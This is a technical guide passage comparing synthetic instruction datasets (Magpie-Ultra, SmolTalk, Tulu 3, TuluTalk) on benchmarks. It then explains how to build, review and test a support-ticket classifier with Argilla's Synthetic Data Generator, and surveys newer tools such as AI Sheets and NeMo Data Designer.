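Before settling on this mixture, the SmolLM2 team fine-tuned its 1.7-billion-parameter base model separately on several datasets. MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects. MagPie-Pro-MT is the version of MagPie-Pro with two exchanges per conversation.

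| Test | OpenHermes2.5 | UltraChat | MagPie-Pro | MagPie-Pro-MT | Magpie-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 30.01 | 27.26 | 30.45 | 31.66 | 35.49 |
| MT-Bench | 1.02 | 4.66 | 4.31 | 5.40 | 5.22 |
| GSM8K | 42.91 | 30.40 | 14.56 | 20.55 | 24.34 |
| MATH | 12.76 | 9.06 | 6.64 | 7.84 | 13.56 |
| ARC Challenge | 40.27 | 41.21 | 36.01 | 36.69 | 37.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | 20.32 | 15.79 | 12.19 | 11.97 | 12.01 |

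Magpie-Ultra has the best scores on IFEval and MATH, and it beats the single-turn MagPie-Pro on everything except MMLU-Pro. It is hard to say why, since it has a stronger generator, system prompts, more turns and different filters. The extra turns probably explain much of the gain on MT-Bench, because MagPie-Pro-MT did slightly better there with the weaker Llama 3 70B.

OpenHermes2.5 and UltraChat score well above Magpie-Ultra on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. OpenHermes2.5 includes MetaMathQA, a set of math problems that particularly helps with GSM8K. When the team made MetaMathQA 20% of a mixture with Magpie-Ultra and the three smaller Smol datasets, the GSM8K score rose from 19.9 to 47.1. OpenHermes2.5's MT-Bench score of 1.02 is almost the lowest possible, so something probably went wrong in that run, and Magpie-Ultra's lead over it on MT-Bench means little.

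The MMLU-Pro scores are more worrying. The base model scored 19.4, so training on Magpie-Ultra alone seems to have made it worse at answering knowledge questions, assuming the team ran the test the same way both times. With the full SmolTalk mixture, the score recovered to 18.2. Magpie-Ultra therefore seems better as the conversational part of a mixture than as the only training data.

For its models with 135 million and 360 million parameters, the team removed function calling and the hard examples from Magpie-Ultra, citing the models' smaller capacity. A model that can't solve a difficult problem may learn only to produce text that looks like a solution, and its training time is better spent on examples it can learn from. This is plausible, but *SmolLM2* doesn't compare the small models trained with and without the hard examples.

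### SmolTalk against Tulu 3

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared SmolTalk with the fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, a family of open models from Ai2. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to label every sample in both datasets, and found that 70% of SmolTalk samples have more than one exchange, compared with 5% of Tulu samples. Most of SmolTalk's multi-turn conversations about mathematics and code come from Magpie-Ultra. Overall, mathematics makes up a larger share of the Tulu data (36%) than of SmolTalk (23%).

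The extra turns may make vague questions less of a problem in a dataset. Poor questions usually had poor responses in single-turn samples, but in longer conversations the responses were often good anyway because later messages cleared up the confusion.

Djuhera and colleagues then fine-tuned the same base models on each dataset and ran 14 tests. They also built a smaller mixture, TuluTalk, from the best-rated samples of both. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

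| Training data | Samples | Average of 14 tests | HumanEval (code) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 data | 940,000 | 50.32 | 58.54 | 46.41 |
| SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 51.38 | 54.51 | 55.74 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 | 56.49 | 53.16 |

About 0.67 points of SmolTalk's 1.06-point lead over the Tulu data come from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The ranking also depends on the base model, with SmolTalk slightly ahead on two of Hugging Face's small models and the Tulu data ahead on both Qwen2.5 models.

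TuluTalk had the highest average with all five base models, which is stronger evidence than its 0.24-point lead here. Its development also showed that strict filtering can make a mixture worse. In a trial at about a tenth of the size, Djuhera and colleagues kept only the highest-rated samples, and the mixture did worse than a random tenth of SmolTalk. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking questions from 20% to 12%. Relaxing the filter to restore 3,000 samples from neglected categories helped, but the result was still slightly behind SmolTalk at that size.

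The paper's full results also contain an error. The rows for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, are identical for every model and dataset. The printed averages are correct only if the Llama scores on GPQA were about 28 or 29, not the 38 to 43 in the table. Those lower scores are consistent with the GPQA results in the smaller trial, so someone probably copied the MuSR row by mistake after calculating the averages. Averages calculated from the wrong numbers would still rank the three datasets in the same order.

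All of these results are for whole data mixtures. Magpie-Ultra is the largest part of SmolTalk, but only a training run without it could show how much it contributed.

### Reuse in later training data

Hugging Face released SmolLM3 in July 2025. Its fine-tuning data has 1.8 billion tokens from 12 datasets without reasoning traces and 10 with them. In a reasoning trace, a model works through a problem before answering. The European Open Source AI Index identifies this data as SmolTalk2. A later training set on Hugging Face includes SmolTalk2 rows with "smol-magpie-ultra" and "no_think" in their labels, so SmolLM3 was evidently trained on Magpie-Ultra for answers without visible reasoning. One of these rows is a question about photographing geysers in Yellowstone, with a request for flowing paragraphs without bold text that a later builder may have added.

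Magpie-Ultra also appears in other mixtures. TuluTalk draws on SmolTalk, and Hugging Face's *typakos sft dataset* page shows a Magpie-Ultra conversation about the curvature of surfaces in a collection that also has questions in Greek. Anyone combining several of these datasets should check for duplicates, because the same conversation may appear under different source labels.

The questions may stay useful for longer than the answers. To get enough reasoning data for SmolLM3, Hugging Face took prompts from existing datasets without reasoning and had a newer model, Qwen3-32B, answer them. Someone could do the same with Magpie-Ultra's questions and a current model. In a three-turn conversation, though, the second and third questions respond to what Llama 3.1 405B wrote, so it is safest to keep only the first question and regenerate the rest.

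## The Synthetic Data Generator: making a dataset without code

The Synthetic Data Generator is an app for people who need something like 500 labelled support tickets. FinePersonas and Magpie-Ultra are not much use for such requests. At launch, the app could make datasets for text classification and chat. The team soon added datasets for systems that look up documents before answering a question.

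### From sign-in to a published dataset

The user signs in with a Hugging Face account. According to Argilla's README, the app asks for permission to read, write and manage the account's repositories and to call hosted models. That is a lot of access for an app that only needs to upload a dataset, so a company may prefer to run its own copy.

On the first screen, the user describes the data and presses "Create". A model turns the description into a system prompt, and the app shows a few sample rows. For classification, a model also suggests labels, which the user can change. *Introducing the Synthetic Data Generator* recommends a detailed description with example uses.

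On the second screen, the user can edit the system prompt and settings and generate a new sample as many times as needed. The app cuts sample texts off at 256 tokens, so a text that stops mid-sentence may be complete in the full run.

On the last screen, the user chooses a name, an owner, the number of rows and the temperature. The app then generates the dataset and uploads it to Hugging Face and to Argilla's labelling tool. The times below use the speeds the team reported in December 2024 and January 2025.

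| Task | What the user supplies | What the model writes | Time for 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | A description and a list of labels | A text, then its label | 10 minutes |
| Chat | A description of the assistant | A user's message, then a response | 25 minutes |
| Retrieval | Files, an existing dataset or a description | A question about a passage, then an answer | 40 minutes from files, an hour from a description |

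### What distilabel does for each task

**Text classification.** distilabel first uses a task named GenerateTextClassificationData to have the model write a text. Argilla's *Generate synthetic text classification data* includes the full prompt, which instructs the model to write a text, its correct label and a plausible but wrong label. The prompt also instructs the model to keep the label's own words out of the text, because they would make the example too easy.

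Two settings, difficulty and clarity, change this prompt. Difficulty is the level of education a reader needs to understand the text (high school, college or PhD), and clarity ranges from "clear" to "ambiguous", according to Argilla's *GenerateTextClassificationData*. If the user leaves either setting on "mixed", distilabel picks a value at random.

The app then has the model reread the text and choose one or more of the user's labels. In *textcat-review*, an October 2024 code change by sdiazlor, the temperature is 0.9 for writing and 0.7 for labelling. Because the same model writes and labels the text, it may repeat a mistake from the writing step when it labels.

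The app uses the Magpie method to generate chat data and doesn't support OpenAI's service for this task. Argilla provides pre-query templates only for Llama 3 and Qwen2, so users have to supply their own for other model families.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives both to a language model. The Synthetic Data Generator splits uploaded files into passages and writes a question and an answer for each. It can also write questions that a passage does not answer, which help train the search part of the system, according to Hugging Face's *Fine-tune ModernBERT for RAG with Synthetic Data* (2025).

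The answers need checking against the passages. The app evidently produced a retrieval script on Hugging Face whose system prompt instructs the model to use its own knowledge if the document doesn't contain the answer. Even a correct answer could therefore have no support in its passage, which is a serious fault in data for training or testing a system that relies on its documents.

The app can show the distilabel script for a dataset, but the script may be incomplete. The retrieval script has "None" as the name of its source dataset, and a classification script on Hugging Face has "None" as its task description. Someone probably saved both before filling in the first screen. Neither script sets a temperature.

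### Rows, models and running the app locally

The app generates at most 1,000 rows by default. A classification dataset needs two model replies per row. Starting with 50 or 100 rows makes sense, because a fault in the description will appear in every row.

As in the Magpie tests, a higher temperature adds variety at some cost in quality, so a low one is better for labelling.

The default model is Llama 3.1 8B, which was free to use through Hugging Face when the app came out. The free allowance may no longer be enough for a large run. By August 2025, Hugging Face's *Introducing AI Sheets* (2025) was recommending a paid subscription with 20 times the monthly allowance to people who ran a similar tool on their own computers. A user can switch to a larger model or another provider by duplicating the Space and changing its settings. The copy should be private, since other people could otherwise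 use it at the owner's expense.

The app also runs on the user's own computer:

```bash
pip install synthetic-dataset-generator

export HF_TOKEN="hf_..."
export MODEL="meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
export MAX_NUM_ROWS=2000
export SAVE_LOCAL_DIR="./tickets"

python -c "from synthetic_dataset_generator import launch; launch()"
```

These settings raise the row limit and save the dataset to a folder instead of uploading it. The app still sends every prompt to Hugging Face, which may be a problem if the prompts contain confidential documents. To avoid this, the user can run an open model locally with Ollama. Argilla provides a Docker setup that installs the app, Ollama and the labelling tool together.

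### A support-ticket classifier

Suppose a web-hosting company wants to send each customer email to the right team. Its four labels are "billing", "account access", "technical fault" and "cancellation". A reasonable description would be:

> Customers send short emails to the support desk of a web-hosting company. They are often annoyed or in a hurry, and some make typos. They describe their problem without naming a department. Classify each email by the team that should deal with it first.

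The user sets one label per text, high-school difficulty, mixed clarity and 500 rows. These invented rows show what to look for in the result:

| Text | Label | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| my shop page has been blank since last nite, I have orders waiting!! | technical fault | Good |
| You charged me twice in March. Please refund one payment. | billing | Correct but easy |
| You took two payments from me in March. Please refund one of them. | billing | Nearly the same as the row above |
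| I want to cancel, but the password email never arrives. | cancellation | Wrong, because the customer has to get into the account first |

The 500 texts may include near-duplicates, because they all come from almost the same prompt and the classification pipeline has no deduplication step. Sorting the texts alphabetically will reveal repeated openings, and a search by meaning in Argilla will find paraphrases. If there are many, the user could replace the single run with five runs of 100 rows, each describing a different kind of customer. FinePersonas is a good source of ideas for these customers.

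**Uneven classes.** An even split would give each label 125 rows, but the app has no setting for this, and the result can be far from even. Argilla's tutorial used the same distilabel task, outside the app, to write news articles on four topics, with each prompt listing two of them at random for the model to choose from. Of the 555 articles with a valid topic, 275 were about science and technology and only 64 about sport. Science and technology should have been an option in about 288 prompts, so the model seems to have used it almost every time. With the same imbalance, the rarest ticket label would have about 58 rows. The simplest fix is another run that asks only for that kind of ticket.

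**Wrong or missing labels.** The same tutorial generated 720 rows, including some for a second task, telling fact from opinion. Twenty had no label, and five had a label that wasn't on the list, such as "Opinion Based" instead of "Opinion-based". A filter can easily find these, but someone has to read the rows to find labels that are on the list but incorrect. The description also needs the word "first", because without it two labels would be equally correct for the fourth ticket above.

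The generated tickets may be too easy to classify. A quick test is to sort them by a few keywords, such as "refund", "password", "error" and "cancel". If that labels nearly every row correctly, a classifier can learn little from the data beyond those keywords. Setting clarity to "ambiguous" produces harder tickets, but probably also more wrong labels.

The generated texts may not match the description, so they are also worth checking against it. In Hugging Face's *Fine-tune ModernBERT for text classification using synthetic data* (2024), a member of the Argilla team asked the app for texts of at least 2,000 words, but the row printed in the article has 64 words. The app's default limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, would have ruled out 2,000 words anyway.

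### Review, training and a test on real tickets

The app's "Open in Argilla" button opens the new dataset in the labelling tool. In Argilla's classification tutorial, each generated label appears as a suggestion, which the reviewer either submits or corrects. At ten seconds a ticket, one person could check all 500 in under an hour and a half, so checking only a sample would save too little time to be worthwhile.

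Argilla can also import a dataset already on Hugging Face. The user chooses which columns to show and what to ask the reviewers, without writing code. Argilla's *Build Fine-Tuning and Evaluation datasets on the Hub* (2024) notes two things that matter for customer data: the first version could import only public datasets, and by default any Hugging Face user can sign in and add labels.

AutoTrain, Hugging Face's no-code training tool, can then train the classifier. The user opens a copy of it, selects "Text Classification", enters the dataset's name and starts the run. For a synthetic news dataset with eight categories, the run took a couple of minutes on hardware that was free in December 2024. The company can put the resulting model online or call it from a few lines of Python.

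Testing on synthetic tickets can't show whether the classifier works on real ones. If the generator uses the word "invoice" in every billing ticket, a classifier that only looks for that word will label them all correctly, both in the training set and in any test set from the same source. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, since a classifier that learns the generator's mistakes scores higher on such a test set by repeating them.

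Both of the team's classification examples have this weakness. For the ModernBERT article, the team used the app to generate 1,000 texts in 26 categories in about 20 minutes, then trained a small model on 900 of them. The model had an F1 score of 0.89 (1 is perfect) on the other 100, but these were written by the same generator and included only about four texts per category. The team then tried the model on "Smoking is bad for your health", a sentence that contains the name of the correct category. In the distilabel tutorial, a fact-or-opinion classifier reached 91% accuracy on synthetic articles, then labelled a plain statement about the expected release date of a new iPhone as opinion.

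The company should therefore have its support staff label a few hundred real tickets and keep them out of both the training data and the prompts. With n tickets and a measured accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 tickets and 85% accuracy, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the classifier is useful, but not to choose between two versions that differ by a point or two. The tickets should come from an ordinary week so their mix of subjects is realistic.

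### Adoption and maintenance

Argilla's Space had 458 likes in March 2025, and Argilla's code for the app had 570 stars on GitHub in April 2026. distilabel had 2,970 stars in December 2025, according to Good First Issue's *argilla-io/distilabel* page. These figures measure interest, and people may well have used the app without leaving a like or a star.

The best-documented uses are the team's own. Besides the ModernBERT classifier, the team made 1,000 rows about human rights, half of them from the European Convention on Human Rights and the Universal Declaration, and trained two search models on them. Hugging Face's article gives sample answers but no scores. In one sample, the system with the original models failed to find the right to a fair trial, while the system with the trained models cited Article 6 of the Convention. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the training helped.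 Version 1.5.0 of distilabel also included a ready-made pipeline for instruction data based on the app.

According to Argilla's README, the app's original developers have stopped working on it and plan no new features, fixes or updates, but volunteers are welcome to take over. The code may still work, but changes in the services it depends on could break it. One user's copy of the Space was already failing to build in November 2025.

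distilabel's position is slightly better. Its original authors have left too, but a newer notice than the one quoted earlier, on Ecosyste.ms' *distilabel* page, says that community members have joined as maintainers and are preparing a release. Someone updated the code as recently as 8 December 2025. Even so, Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of distilabel* still listed version 1.5.3 as the latest in February 2026, when it was about a year old. The authors of Argilla's labelling tool have also moved on, according to ecosyste.ms, so all three parts of the process now depend on volunteers or on nothing changing.

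### Newer tools

Hugging Face's AI Sheets, released in August 2025, is the closest replacement for someone who doesn't program. It looks like a spreadsheet in which each new column has its own prompt. It creates five rows from a description, and the user can extend these to 1,000. When the user corrects a cell or marks it as good, the tool adds that cell to the prompt as an example, so the next rows should be closer to what the user wants.

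Hugging Face recommends starting from a description only when accuracy and variety are not critical, and importing real data otherwise. If the web-hosting company already has thousands of old tickets, it would do better to have a model label those and then correct the labels. Invented tickets are more useful for a new product, or when privacy rules prevent the company from using real ones.

Of the newer tools, *NeMo Data Designer* is the best choice for people who can write some code or a configuration file, and Nvidia was still developing it in September 2026. It has the same cycle of preview and revision as Argilla's app, but it can also prevent uneven classes by drawing each row's label from fixed proportions before the model writes the text. With equal proportions, 500 tickets would include about 125 for each of the four labels. Later steps can check the rows and reject bad ones. An add-on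 from Nvidia makes retrieval data from documents and includes the deduplication and quality checks that Argilla's app lacks.

SDG Hub, Red Hat's open-source Python framework, is another option for retrieval (Red Hat, 2026). Its ready-made pipeline first picks out a document's main topics, then produces questions and answers with the passages they come from. Red Hat intends these for testing a RAG system, with separate scores for finding the right passage and answering correctly.
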